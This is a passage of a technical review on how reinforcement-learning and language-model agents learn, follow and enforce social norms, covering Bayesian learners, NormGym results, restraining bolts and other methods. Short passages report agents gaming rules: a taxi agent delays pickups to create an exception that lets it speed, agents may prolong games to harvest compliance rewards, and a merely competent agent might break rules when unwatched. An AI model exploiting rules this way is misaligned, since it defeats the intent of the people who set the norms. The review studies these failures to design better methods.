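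The agents plan using a model of the environment. Most of the time, an agent looks for the most rewarding course of action that breaks no prohibition it accepts. When an obligation is triggered, the agent looks for a way to fulfil it instead, and if several are triggered, it deals with them in order. Averaging over every possible combination of norms would take too much computation, so the agents use one of two shortcuts. With thresholding, an agent obeys every norm to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.95. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys them for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again.

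### One update, step by step

Suppose a candidate norm forbids taking apples from other agents' land, and the newcomer gives it a probability of 0.05, the starting value in the experiments. The newcomer sees a neighbour standing next to an apple on another agent's land. For simplicity, assume the neighbour can only take the apple, worth 1 point, or walk on, worth 0, and that later events don't matter.

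The newcomer assumes that others choose an action with probability proportional to $e^Q$, where Q is the action's value. Without the norm, the neighbour would walk on with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. With the norm, the violation cost of 1 cancels the value of the apple, so the neighbour would walk on with probability 0.5. The neighbour walks on, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\nu \mid \text{walks on}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.27 \times 0.95} \approx 0.089$$

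One observation has raised the newcomer's belief from 5% to about 9%. After ten such observations, the belief reaches 96%, and a newcomer that uses thresholding begins to obey the norm. If the neighbour had taken the apple instead, the odds in favour of the norm would have fallen by about a third.

The actual agents do this calculation with values from their planner, which take more future steps into account. They update each norm separately, as though it were the only one in force. They also assume that everyone else already knows the norms for certain, so they don't have to work out what each of the others believes.

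### What the watchers learned

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran every condition 13 times, enough to detect a large effect but possibly not a modest one. In the first experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of these within 300 steps, while Köster and colleagues' earlier agents needed millions of steps to form conventions. The comparison favors the new method, because the Bayesian learner started with a working model of its world and a list of candidate norms that included all five.

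The learner inferred one norm poorly, the obligation of farmers to pay cleaners in apples. A farmer had to chase its cleaner to pay it and often failed, and the learner counted these failures as evidence against the obligation. After 300 steps, its average confidence in the obligation was only 0.4.

The learner also accepted many norms that the community didn't have. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. These averages imply that it accepted about 13 norms, nine of them false. Some of the false norms followed from real ones, since a duty to clean the river when it is 30% dirty is also a duty to clean it at 40%. Others came from the environment. Learners inferred a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning kept the river from ever getting that dirty.

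The second experiment measured the group's performance. Total reward kept rising and few apple fields dried out when the experienced agents followed the five norms, but fields dried out quickly when they followed none. Most of the benefit came from the obligation to clean, while the ban on picking apples in sparse areas made little difference. These results show that the norms were useful, but they are weaker evidence of how well the newcomer learned, since three of the four agents knew the norms from the start.

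The third experiment tested whether norms could persist after the agents that held them died. Six agents with limited lifespans shared the world, two in each role, and whenever one died, a beginner in the same role replaced it. A prohibition on overpicking persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. The learner in the first experiment had learned most of those obligations in 300 steps.

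One reason is that a beginner could see only one other agent in its role, so it had few examples of that role's duties. Another is that these agents used sampling, with a new draw every ten steps. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of an obligation that takes 25 steps to fulfil. It has to draw that obligation three times in a row, which happens about half the time. Each time it gives up, the others have less evidence that the obligation exists. Repeating the experiment with thresholding would show how much of the forgetting was due to sampling.

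In the last experiment, three learners began with no experienced agents to watch. Occasionally an agent drew a norm by chance and obeyed it. The others took its behaviour as evidence for the norm and became more likely to obey it themselves. To check for agreement, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compared two averages of the agents' beliefs. If two agents are 99% sure of a norm and the third is 1% sure, the ordinary average is 66%, but the geometric mean is only 21%. For the leading norms, the ordinary average rose gradually and the geometric mean then rose sharply, so the agents came to agree.

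Many of the norms they agreed on were useless. An obligation on egalitarians to clean the river emerged in about eight of the 13 runs, but so did a ban on moving while the river was more than 55% dirty. A ban on moving while facing east emerged in about six. (The published list gives these shares as 0.61% and 0.46%, apparently fractions misprinted as percentages.) The dirty-river ban could do harm, since an agent that obeyed it could not walk to the river to clean it. No agent punished anyone in these experiments, but once the agents believed in a bad norm, the built-in penalty for violating it was enough to keep it going.

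### If the community is divided

The method assumes that nearly everyone shares and obeys the same norms, and it can mislead the newcomer when this is false. In the apple example, suppose half the community always leaves other agents' apples alone and the other half always takes them. The newcomer expects agents to walk on 27% of the time if there is no norm and 50% of the time if there is one. It sees them walk on half the time, so it eventually becomes certain, wrongly, that everyone shares the norm.

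A better newcomer would consider a third possibility, that the community contains two groups with different rules. It could keep a separate belief for each group, but it would have less evidence about each and would still have to work out which group's rules applied to itself. Sanctions would help, because an agent criticised for taking an apple has probably broken a rule, while one that nobody criticises may not have. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out because they were studying how agents learn what the norms are, and a designer can build in the motive to comply. They point out that their framework could include sanctions, both as evidence that a norm exists and as a reason to obey it.

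### Finding out whom the community follows

If a person or body announces a community's rules, a newcomer may not need to infer each one, but it still has to find out whether others follow them. *Normative Modules*, the study of language-model agents on a simulated farm, adds a module for this task.

At the start of each step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit the community should pick. Before acting, the newcomer uses its language model to predict whether the community would criticise each option and whether each chieftain would. It then compares the chieftains' judgements with the criticism that follows, and uses the weighted majority algorithm to adjust how much it trusts each chieftain.

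In the textbook version of this algorithm, every adviser starts with a weight of 1, which halves after each wrong prediction. Suppose three chieftains recommend apples, bananas and plums. The newcomer picks apples and its neighbours criticise it. The apple chieftain would have approved, so its weight falls to 0.5. If the newcomer then picks plums and its neighbours criticise it again, the plum chieftain's weight also falls to 0.5, leaving the banana chieftain with the most influence. When one of three advisers is always right, a learner that follows the weighted majority can make at most three wrong predictions. Each mistake removes at least a quarter of the total weight, which starts at 3 and can't fall below 1 because the reliable adviser keeps its full weight.

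In one experiment, the only chieftain had no authority. It recommended apples, but the established agents all picked another fruit and criticised anyone who picked apples. A newcomer with the module often obeyed the chieftain when there was one established agent, but almost stopped picking apples when there were five. A newcomer without the module continued to pick a large share of the apples even with five. In the other experiment, several chieftains competed and the community followed one. At least 90% of the time, the newcomer with the module made the choice that this chieftain approved.

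These results are promising, but the tests were small, with three repeats per condition. The established agents followed a fixed script, so their criticism was consistent. The first experiment measured only how often the newcomer picked apples, and an agent can avoid apples without picking the same crop as its neighbours. According to the agents' prompt, the community would be better off with a single crop, but the simulation did not include that benefit, so the study can't show that the module made anyone better off.

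### NormGym

The newcomer on the farm has only a few chieftains to choose between, and the Bayesian learner has a list of 68 candidate rules. In NormGym, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, the newcomer gets no list and has to put the rule into words itself.

The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a language model can't rely on customs from its training data. Twelve are about where agents may go, eleven about how or when they may move, sixteen about the shape of a queue, and eleven about the use of shared space.

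The newcomer spends 200 steps in a café with scripted residents, carrying out errands and revising its belief about the norm. The program then freezes that belief and tests the newcomer in six new episodes, three in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen, such as a library or a bank. Each episode has two goals, such as reaching a seat and then leaving. Li and colleagues arranged the starting points and goals so that an agent taking the shortest route would always break the norm. An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

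| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new place | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Deep Q-learning, simple network | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Deep Q-learning, image network | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

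Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models than those tested, so 55.3% is not the limit of what current models can do.

When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm, its joint success rose by 46.7 percentage points, leaving a shortfall of only 9.3 points. Most of its failures therefore came from not finding the rule. Different models struggled with different rules. Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of the queueing episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on shared space, with 48.5% against Opus 5's 30.3%.

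The human figure shows that people can solve the tasks, which it was meant to check, but it doesn't show how well a typical person does. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, which gives about four attempts per norm, and Li and colleagues report only the best result for each norm. If every attempt either passed or failed, with a 41% chance of passing, the best of four would pass 88% of the time. An average participant could therefore have done worse than Opus 5.

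Li and colleagues gave the deep Q-learning agents, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, far more training. They trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the networks completed nearly every task in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they mostly stopped attempting the tasks. They waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they did nothing else. Standing still rarely broke a norm, while each violation subtracted 20 points, as many as both goals together were worth.

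### Why the models learned so little by watching

The language models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though further violations supplied more evidence. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after it saw others behave properly. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

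In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, residents made 173 such moves and nobody sanctioned them. The model kept its belief until it next broke the rule itself. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner would have dropped the rule quickly, because each of those moves would have lowered the probability it assigned to the rule.

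The design of the test may explain part of this. According to the appendix, other agents' violations appear as red crosses in the image of the scene, while the newcomer's own sanctions also appear in the text. The model's memory covers only the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps in which it was sanctioned, so it could never review all 173 moves at once. Still, residents made about three such moves per step, so even ten steps held about thirty counterexamples. Repeating the test with everyone's sanctions described in the text would show how much of the problem lies in the models.

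Like the Bayesian learner, the models inferred rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were spurious and another 29% repeated the task instructions. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several forbidden areas. Following an invented rule may require only a detour, which would help explain why Opus 5 scored highest despite inferring so many.

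Li and colleagues tested whether the models were just copying the residents. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly and gave all the residents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six. On one of the other two, it inferred a rule about queueing and giving way from the pauses, and missed the real rule about which door to use.

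Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The untrained model never succeeded. The best version, trained both to choose permissible actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm, succeeded in seven of 51 episodes (13.7%). When given a record of earlier behaviour, this version judged proposed moves correctly 83.6% of the time, but in the full game it still barely changed its beliefs after watching others.

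### Exceptions to a rule

NormGym's norms never change during an episode and have no exceptions, but many real rules change and have exceptions. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) describes a system that learns rules it can later override. The system starts with recordings of expert behaviour and alternates between two kinds of learning. A deep Q-learner looks for the best way to reach its goal. When it prefers an action that the experts never took, the system treats that action as a likely violation. A logic-based program then generalises from such cases to a readable rule, such as "driving off the road is invalid", and the system subtracts a penalty from the Q-learner's reward whenever the Q-learner breaks that rule.

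Because each rule is only a penalty, the agent can break one rule to obey another. In a traffic simulation, the system first learned a rule to stay on the road. Deane and Ray then added recordings from a larger map in which a pothole blocked the way. The system learned a rule against driving into the pothole and gave it a larger penalty, as it does for every new rule. The car then left the road to get around the pothole and came back. If the first rule had been an absolute ban, the car would have been stuck.

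Giving newer rules larger penalties works when the newer rule is the exception. If the system learned about the pothole first and the road second, the same weighting would favour staying on the road. Deane and Ray let a person suggest an exception or reject a proposed rule, which could prevent such mistakes. They demonstrate the method but report no success rates. Like the Bayesian learner, the method may also infer that an action is forbidden when experts simply never needed it.

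### Norms between a driver and a pedestrian

Some expectations are hard to write as a list of permitted and forbidden acts. When a pedestrian and a driver approach the same spot, each has to judge within seconds who will go first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 such encounters between 96 people in a simple computer game. Both players started with 50 points, lost points for changing speed, and could win another 50 by crossing first. If they collided, both lost all their points and received a further penalty of 100 points for the driver and 150 for the pedestrian.

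By comparing good encounters with bad ones, the researchers identified three principles:

- *Outcome predictability* means that it becomes clear early on who will go first. The researchers measured this by the entropy of a network's prediction. If pedestrian first, car first and collision are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits, and if one outcome has a 90% chance and the others 5% each, it is 0.57.
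- *Value alignment* means that one player claims priority and the other yields. An angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic) describes each player's behaviour, and in good encounters the two angles add up to about 90°.
- *Advantage awareness* means that the player who is closer or faster usually goes first.

The researchers added these principles to a language model's prompt and trained a small, fast network to copy its decisions. In games with 24 new participants, the network and its human partner together scored 43% more than pairs of people had, and nearly four times as much as with a network that copied a model without the principles. Networks trained to imitate people did worse. The one trained on only the best encounters did worst of these, probably because its training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start.

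A version trained by reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The estimated probability of a collision settled at about 0.15 for an agent with rewards based only on the task, and fell to about 0.05 for one with extra rewards based on the principles. But the second agent's penalty for collision risk was also twice as large, which could explain some of the difference.

The researchers found the principles and gave them to the agent, so the study does not show a newcomer discovering norms. The principles are also closer to conventions than to social norms, because the players did not punish one another. The study still suggests that copying behaviour is a poor substitute for knowing why it works.

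### Competence or fixed values

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell consider why a machine should learn norms after it joins a community when its designers could give it good values beforehand. Hadfield also co-wrote NormGym and *Normative Modules*.

Their argument starts from the fact that no set of instructions covers every case. They imagine an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large shop. The owner's only instruction was to consider price, quality and reliability. A local politician asks the agent to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. Another supplier has won a small court judgment against the shop and wants to be paid before delivering again. A human employee would fill the gap in the instructions by asking what law and custom require. But laws and customs also have gaps, and communities rely on courts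 and similar institutions to settle new cases. The answers also change, as when a country begins to require seat belts. Values fixed in training will therefore be incomplete from the start and will go out of date.

The essay also raises a concern about enforcement. Much of a society's order depends on ordinary people refusing to deal with cheats. If AI agents replace many of these people and don't react to misconduct, others will have less reason to behave well. The 2025 ICML talk *Alignment is social* makes a related case against aligning AI by collecting individual preferences. It argues that human societies get people to behave well by judging conduct through shared social processes, without giving everyone the same preferences.

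Hadfield and colleagues define normative competence by comparing a newcomer with an agent that already knows the community's rules and how it enforces them. A newcomer is competent to within ε if it scores at most ε below the informed agent across a range of communities. If newcomers can learn a rule only by breaking it, ε cannot be smaller than the penalty for breaking it. In NormGym, this penalty would be 20 points, as much as the newcomer gets for completing its whole task. The models' weakness at learning by watching matters because a newcomer that can learn from others' mistakes avoids this penalty.

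The essay distinguishes competence from compliance. A competent agent predicts sanctions and avoids them, so it might break a rule whenever nobody is watching. A compliant agent follows the community's classification even when it could violate it unpunished. The essay measures compliance by counting how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would in the community's equilibrium, whether or not anyone punishes them.

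One objection to both definitions is that they don't distinguish good norms from bad ones. If a workplace mocks anyone who reports safety problems, a competent newcomer will soon learn to keep quiet, and a compliant one will keep quiet even when it could report a problem anonymously. *Normative Modules* also warns that agents able to choose between institutions might use that ability for antisocial ends.

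The essay's partial answer is that communities sit inside larger ones, which limit what the smaller ones may do. In the United States, for example, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly but may not abuse children. A newcomer that understood these layers would know that the law overrides workplace custom and protects people who report safety problems. The essay also calls for agents that can tell a deliberate challenge to a norm from an ordinary mistake, and proposes new, democratically controlled institutions that agents could consult about unclear cases.

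This works only if the highest authority is decent. If the law requires something cruel, an agent that takes all its standards from the community has no grounds to refuse. The case against relying only on fixed values is strong, but it does not show that an agent needs none. A few firm limits, such as a refusal to help harm people, would still let it learn where to queue and which door to use. The designers would have to choose those limits, and would face the essay's first problem again on a much smaller scale.

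## How the two levels affect each other, and how the methods compare

A newcomer hardly changes the community it joins, so the norm stays much the same while the newcomer learns. In most of the other designs, the norm level and the task level both change during training, and each learns from experience the other supplies. The combination can therefore fail even if each level would work well on its own.

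### How norms and behaviour reach each other

A norm can affect behaviour in five ways. Supervisors give *advice*, which changes how their subordinates learn. Agents may *observe* the norm directly, as with the colour on the altar or the current limit in Cheang's pool. A *pseudoreward* gives an agent an internal motive, while a *penalty* comes from other agents or the environment. A *planning constraint* removes some actions before the agent compares the rest, as in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner.

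Agents that learn from penalties adjust slowly when the rules change, and they take longer to notice a softer rule than a harsher one. Suppose again that an agent gains 2 points by breaking a harvest limit, that the regulator detects a quarter of violations, and that obeying is worth 0. If the regulator raises the penalty from 4 to 12, the average value of a violation falls from 1 to −1. An agent that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result needs about seven violations before the estimate drops below 0, and it soon makes them because it is still breaking the limit. If the regulator then lowers the penalty to 4 again, the agent needs about seven more violations to bring its estimate back above 0, but now it breaks the limit only when it explores. If it does so in one decision out of twenty, it takes about 140 decisions to adjust.

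A planning constraint or a visible rule can take effect immediately. But a constrained agent never learns what the reward for the forbidden action would have been, and a visible rule helps only agents that have learned what it means.

In the other direction, the norm level learns from subordinates' *reports*, from *sanctions*, from *outcomes* such as the size of the pool, or from *observed conduct*. Each source leaves something out. The sanctions in Vinitsky and colleagues' public record can't show whether another colour would feed the group better. Cheang's regulator, by contrast, learns how the pool is doing but not which agents are taking too much.

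These exchanges can amplify a pattern or correct it. The bandwagon effect in the Classifier Norm Model lets a norm form where none existed, but it can also entrench a bad one. Cheang's trained regulator instead corrects the pattern by lowering the limit when the stock falls. This can keep a norm useful, but only if someone has already decided what counts as going wrong.

### Two moving targets

A change in the norm makes the agents' estimates of what each action earns out of date, and a change in the agents alters the evidence from which the norm level learns. Hierarchical reinforcement learning has the same difficulty within a single agent. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes the feudal version, in which a high-level policy picks subgoals and a low-level policy picks the actions to reach them. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* explains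 that training both policies at once is hard because a change in the lower one can alter the higher one's transitions and rewards.

Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, call the two policies the manager and the worker, and treat them much like separate agents. The manager sets a goal every *k* steps and learns from the task's reward. The worker learns from a pseudoreward for reaching the goal:

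$$r_w = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $g_t$ is the change in state that the manager requests, and $s_{t+1}$ is the next state. If the manager requests a move of 3 metres and the worker moves 1 metre in the right direction, the worker's reward is −2. Early in training, the worker reaches almost none of its goals, so the manager can't distinguish a bad goal from a good one that the worker failed to reach. A regulator has the same problem when its agents have not yet learned to respond to its rules.

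Kreidieh and colleagues add the worker's expected return $\eta_w$ to the manager's objective $\eta_m$, with a weight λ:

$$\eta'_m = \eta_m + \lambda\,\eta_w$$

The manager then favours goals that the worker can reach. In a game where a simulated four-legged robot gathers apples and avoids bombs, this raised the best return from 3.04 to 4.10. It also helped on a simulated highway, where a few automated cars learned to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The weights were small, between 0.005 and 0.02, and larger ones slowed or stopped learning.

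The paper also limits how far the manager's problem can shift between two rounds of training. If the worker's policy changes by at most ε, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, the shift *d* satisfies

$$d \le \sqrt{2k\varepsilon}\left(\frac{b\sqrt{c}}{f}\right)^{2k}$$

where *b* and *f* are upper and lower bounds on the worker's action probabilities and *c* is an upper bound on the transition probabilities. The exponent reflects how small changes in the worker can compound over the *k* steps between goals. The bound is too loose to be of practical use, however. If *k* is 10, *c* is 1 and *b* is twice *f*, then ε must be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ before the bound drops below 1, which *d* can never exceed anyway.

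Small changes also add up between a regulator's decisions. When Cheang's regulator acts every 100 turns, agents that start taking 10 units more per turn remove about 1,000 extra units before it can respond.

### Levels within one agent and between agents

Kreidieh and colleagues' remedy does not transfer easily to separate agents. In their setting, one designer controls both the manager and the worker and can pass training signals from one network to the other. The worker's only aim is to reach the goals the manager sets. Separate agents have their own rewards and may gain by breaking a rule. Competing companies are also unlikely to give a regulator access to their networks.

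The nearest equivalent would be to reward a regulator when agents comply. If the reward gave compliance too much weight, Cheang's regulator could set the limit to the maximum an agent can take in one turn. Every agent would comply, and the pool would soon be empty.

*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) also uses the higher level's estimates of future value to guide the lower level. Among separate agents, this would mean training each one partly on what is good for the group, which a self-interested owner has little reason to allow. In *HAVEN*, Xu, Bai and colleagues coordinate several agents within and between levels, but they study fully cooperative problems, where these conflicts of interest do not arise.

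The Classifier Norm Model combines both arrangements. The designer can prevent the training of an agent's policy from changing that agent's classifier. But the classifier learns from what all the agents do to one another, and the owner of one agent can't stop the other fifteen agents from changing.

### Ways to steady the target

One remedy is to let the levels learn at different speeds. Kreidieh and colleagues update the manager a tenth as often as the worker, which gives the worker time to adapt. A regulator should likewise change more slowly than the agents it regulates. A newcomer's belief, however, has to change faster than the community's norm. Waiting between changes has a similar effect to learning slowly.

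Freezing the norm level, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, removes one moving target altogether, at the price of a norm that can't adapt.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner assumes that everyone else already knows the norms. This is nearly true when one beginner joins three experienced agents, but false when three beginners start together. Each beginner then treats the others' guesses as knowledge, which probably helps explain why those groups agreed on so many useless rules.

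Researchers could also try a remedy from hierarchical reinforcement learning with norms. HIRO, one of the methods Kreidieh and colleagues used for comparison, rewrites the manager's old experience by replacing the goal the manager set with the candidate goal that best explains what the worker did. This could help the regulator in the earlier example of weekly harvest limits. In the second week the limit was 6, but the agents were still taking 14 and the pool shrank. If the regulator recorded that week under a limit of 14, the result would correctly count against the loose limit. To do this, the regulator would need a good model of how the agents behave under each limit once they have adapted.

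Cheang's approach, which trains agents under many different visible rules, is the most promising for a norm that has to keep changing. The rule must be simple enough to display, which is easy for a harvest limit and harder for a classifier's network weights.

### When people write the rules

A designer can also keep the norm stable by writing it in advance. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) describes a shop as an institution whose norms connect roles, actions and objects. The buyer must pick up the goods, pay at the till, and do both in that order. A separate mapping specifies which robot is the buyer and which object counts as the goods. As the robot acts, the program classifies each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral.

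In a simulated shop with 13 items, a robot that received a reward only after satisfying all the norms learned the routine in one of ten runs. Almost all runs succeeded after Tomic and colleagues restricted the robot's detailed information to the objects named in the norms, which cut its inputs from 162 numbers to 39. In a harder version, where the robot also had to leave by the door, it learned better when it received part of the reward as it fulfilled each norm.

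Because the robot had learned about "goods" in general, it could buy a drill instead of batteries without retraining. Another robot used the same policy in a factory, where it had to lift a box from a conveyor belt and take it to a hatch. It usually succeeded, whereas training from scratch did not succeed within 4 million steps. A buyer and a seller that trained in parallel also learned to make and receive a payment at the same moment. Each had to learn while the other's behavior was changing, but the norms stayed fixed.

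These robots had almost nothing to gain by misbehaving, because all their reward came from the norms, apart from a tiny cost per step. The experiments therefore show that robots can learn a routine from norms, but don't test whether norms can restrain a robot that would profit from leaving without paying.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) include such a temptation in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. They train agents to play Pac-Man, where eating a ghost earns 200 points, and use "normative restraining bolts" to forbid eating ghosts. The program turns each norm into a small automaton that tracks events and subtracts points when a violation occurs. The learner can see the automaton's state, which it needs for norms that depend on the past, such as a duty to eat a ghost before reaching a score of 100. The bolts penalise violations rather than reward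 compliance because an agent that earns points for compliance may prolong the game to collect more of them.

With a ban on eating ghosts, violations by agents trained with PPO fell from 3.64 per game to 0.005, and their score fell from 1,498 to 839. But ghosts account for 800 of the 1,795 points available, so an agent that obeys the ban can score at most about 995. Agents therefore earned roughly five-sixths of the points available to them both with and without the ban.

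Neufeld and colleagues also combined the ban with a conflicting duty to eat a ghost early, and gave the duty priority. PPO agents neglected the duty in fewer than 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the minimum of one that it requires. Agents trained with DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, neglected the duty in 41% of games and won only 18%. Learning from screen images failed altogether when the norms conflicted.

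The designers must still choose the size of each penalty. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) presents a method that calculates penalties to enforce a strict order of priority and can handle updates to the norms. However, the calculation needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a small environment. For Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues instead tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms and trained five policies with each combination. The longest training runs took about five hours of processor time per policy, so one set of norms could take about 2,500 hours.

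### Can an agent buy its way out?

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), the agent learns separate estimates of future reward and future norm violations. It first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks from these the one with the highest expected reward. Arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation come from models of several stakeholders, such as the taxi company and the police.

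In one example, a taxi expects 100 points and one violation if it stops on the road to pick up a customer. It expects 60 points and no violations if it drives to a nearby parking space at the legal speed. Under Alcaraz's method, it drives to the parking space, no matter how large the reward for stopping is. If it subtracted a penalty from its reward instead, it would stop on the road whenever the penalty was below 40.

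Neufeld and colleagues argue that such strict priorities can be unreasonable. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a driverless car should never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk. They therefore choose among policies using a score that gives higher-priority norms more, but not unlimited, weight. In their main experiments, each level of priority counts ten times as much as the one below. A policy that improves compliance with a norm by one percentage point is worth choosing only if it reduces compliance at the level below by less than ten points.

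Alcaraz addresses the same problem with a tolerance, which lets the agent consider actions with slightly more expected violations than the safest one. This allows the car to leave the garage, but the tolerance applies separately to each decision. With a tolerance of 0.3, ten risky decisions could add up to three expected violations. For long tasks, a limit on total risk would be safer.

Fixing the rules does not fully remove the moving-target problem, because an agent's behaviour can determine which exceptions apply. In one of Alcaraz's simulations, a taxi with a passenger could exceed the speed limit in the evening, when it counted as running late. Waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, so the agent learned to delay the pickup until evening. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance.

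Under the proposed remedy, an agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The agent then tries not to exploit exceptions it has created, unless it created them while properly pursuing another goal. The most complete version behaved as intended in all six test cases, while an agent that only maximised reward did so in one. The cases are very small, and Alcaraz constructed them from the same definition as the remedy, so the method still needs testing in richer environments.

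### Good behaviour without a norm

Some methods avoid the coupling problem because they have no norm level, so their agents don't have to learn what a community approves of. Hughes and colleagues' agents are penalized when rewards are unequal, and Caftory and colleagues' agents learn from a reward that predicts how well the whole group will do. Woodgate and Ajmeri use ethical principles to build concern for others into their agents.

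Groups with an enforced norm and groups that rely on built-in motives respond differently when an agent without the motive joins. If the group enforces a norm, others punish the newcomer for free-riding, and it may learn to contribute. Agents that merely prefer to restrain themselves would leave it more apples to take. Inequality-averse agents are a partial exception, since some may punish it. A well-meaning newcomer would also find it hard to learn what a group relying on built-in motives expects, since there is no rule for it to read and the others may never criticise anyone.

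### The methods compared

| Method | Where the norm is stored | Who or what writes it | What must be public | Do agents learn to enforce it? | Can people read it? | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention (Sen and Airiau) | Agents' habits | Nobody | Partners' actions | No enforcement | No | Groups that rarely mix may settle on different conventions |
| Supervisors (Yang and colleagues) | Ratings and bans | Supervisors | Reports to supervisors | No, subordinates cannot break bans | Yes | A biased supervisor can mislead its cluster |
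| Paid punishment (Köster and colleagues) | Environment's code | Designer | Marks on offenders | Yes | By the designer | Depends on payments from the environment |
| Classifier Norm Model (Vinitsky and colleagues) | A classifier in each agent | The group, through sanctions | Sanctions and their context | Yes | No | Decays unless frozen, and may select an inferior norm |
| Regulator (Cheang) | A limit and a fine | Regulator | Current limit and state of the pool | No, fines are automatic | Yes | The pool can collapse between changes |
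| Learned explicit rules (Agrawal and colleagues) | A rule list in each agent | Agents | Actions and, in some versions, explanations | No, sanctioning is built in | Yes | Rules can use only the features supplied |
| Newcomer's belief (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan) | Probabilities in each agent | Agent, from others' conduct | Others' actions | No | Yes | Accepts many false norms |
| Institution (Tomic and colleagues) | Formal description | People | Roles and relevant events | No | Yes | Learning fails in complex settings if feedback is too sparse |
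| Restraining bolts (Neufeld and colleagues) | Automata and penalties | People | Events that count as violations | No | Yes | Fails on conflicting norms when learning from images |
| Strict priority (Alcaraz) | Norms and arguments | People | Facts that trigger norms and exceptions | No | Yes | Agents may create exceptions for themselves |

None of these methods combines a readable rule that the group chooses with enforcement that agents learn for themselves. Gupta and colleagues' language-model agents come closest, since they vote on written policies and can punish one another, though punishing doesn't reduce their own payoff.

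### Why published scores cannot be ranked

Even games with the same name can differ a lot, as the two versions of Allelopathic Harvest do. The Pac-Man grid in Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) has 15 squares, one ghost and a maximum score of 599 for a player that eats no ghosts. The 2026 maze is 5 by 18 squares and has two ghosts. A score of 590 would be nearly perfect in the first game but poor in the second.

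The methods also receive different information. For example, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan supply a list of candidate norms, while NormGym does not. Neufeld and colleagues compared their bolts with two other methods on Pac-Man, and the bolts usually did better. But the bolts trained on more experience, while the other methods needed a model of the environment and the norms, so each had an advantage that the scores don't reflect. On the norms that allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts, one of the other methods also committed fewer violations than the DQN version of the bolts, although it scored lower.

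Weak baselines, like those of Agrawal and colleagues and of Cheang, can make a method look better than it is, but how researchers score punishment may matter most. Suppose a group in the foraging game collects 10,000 points of berries and carries out 100 correct punishments, each of which takes 35 points from the target and gives the punisher a net 15. The same behaviour can then receive very different scores. Counting only berries gives 10,000. Subtracting the targets' losses gives 6,500, and adding the punishers' gains as well gives 8,000. If the environment had not given the punishers 35 points each time, this last total would have been 4,500.

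### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison would fix the game, the number of agents, their preferences and the task-level learning algorithm. Allelopathic Harvest with 16 agents would be a good choice, because it contains both the start-up problem and the free-rider problem, and a norm can be as simple as an approved colour. Every method should have the same amount of experience, including any used to tune it. For the Pac-Man penalties, that total would include the 500 policies trained for each set of norms during the search.

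Researchers should test each method twice, first with the information it was designed to use and then with the same minimal information for every method, such as nearby agents' actions and visible sanctions. They should separately report the harvest, the reward punished agents lose, the reward punishers give up in order to punish, and any reward added from outside. Readers could then see whether the agents sustain a norm themselves or depend on the added reward.

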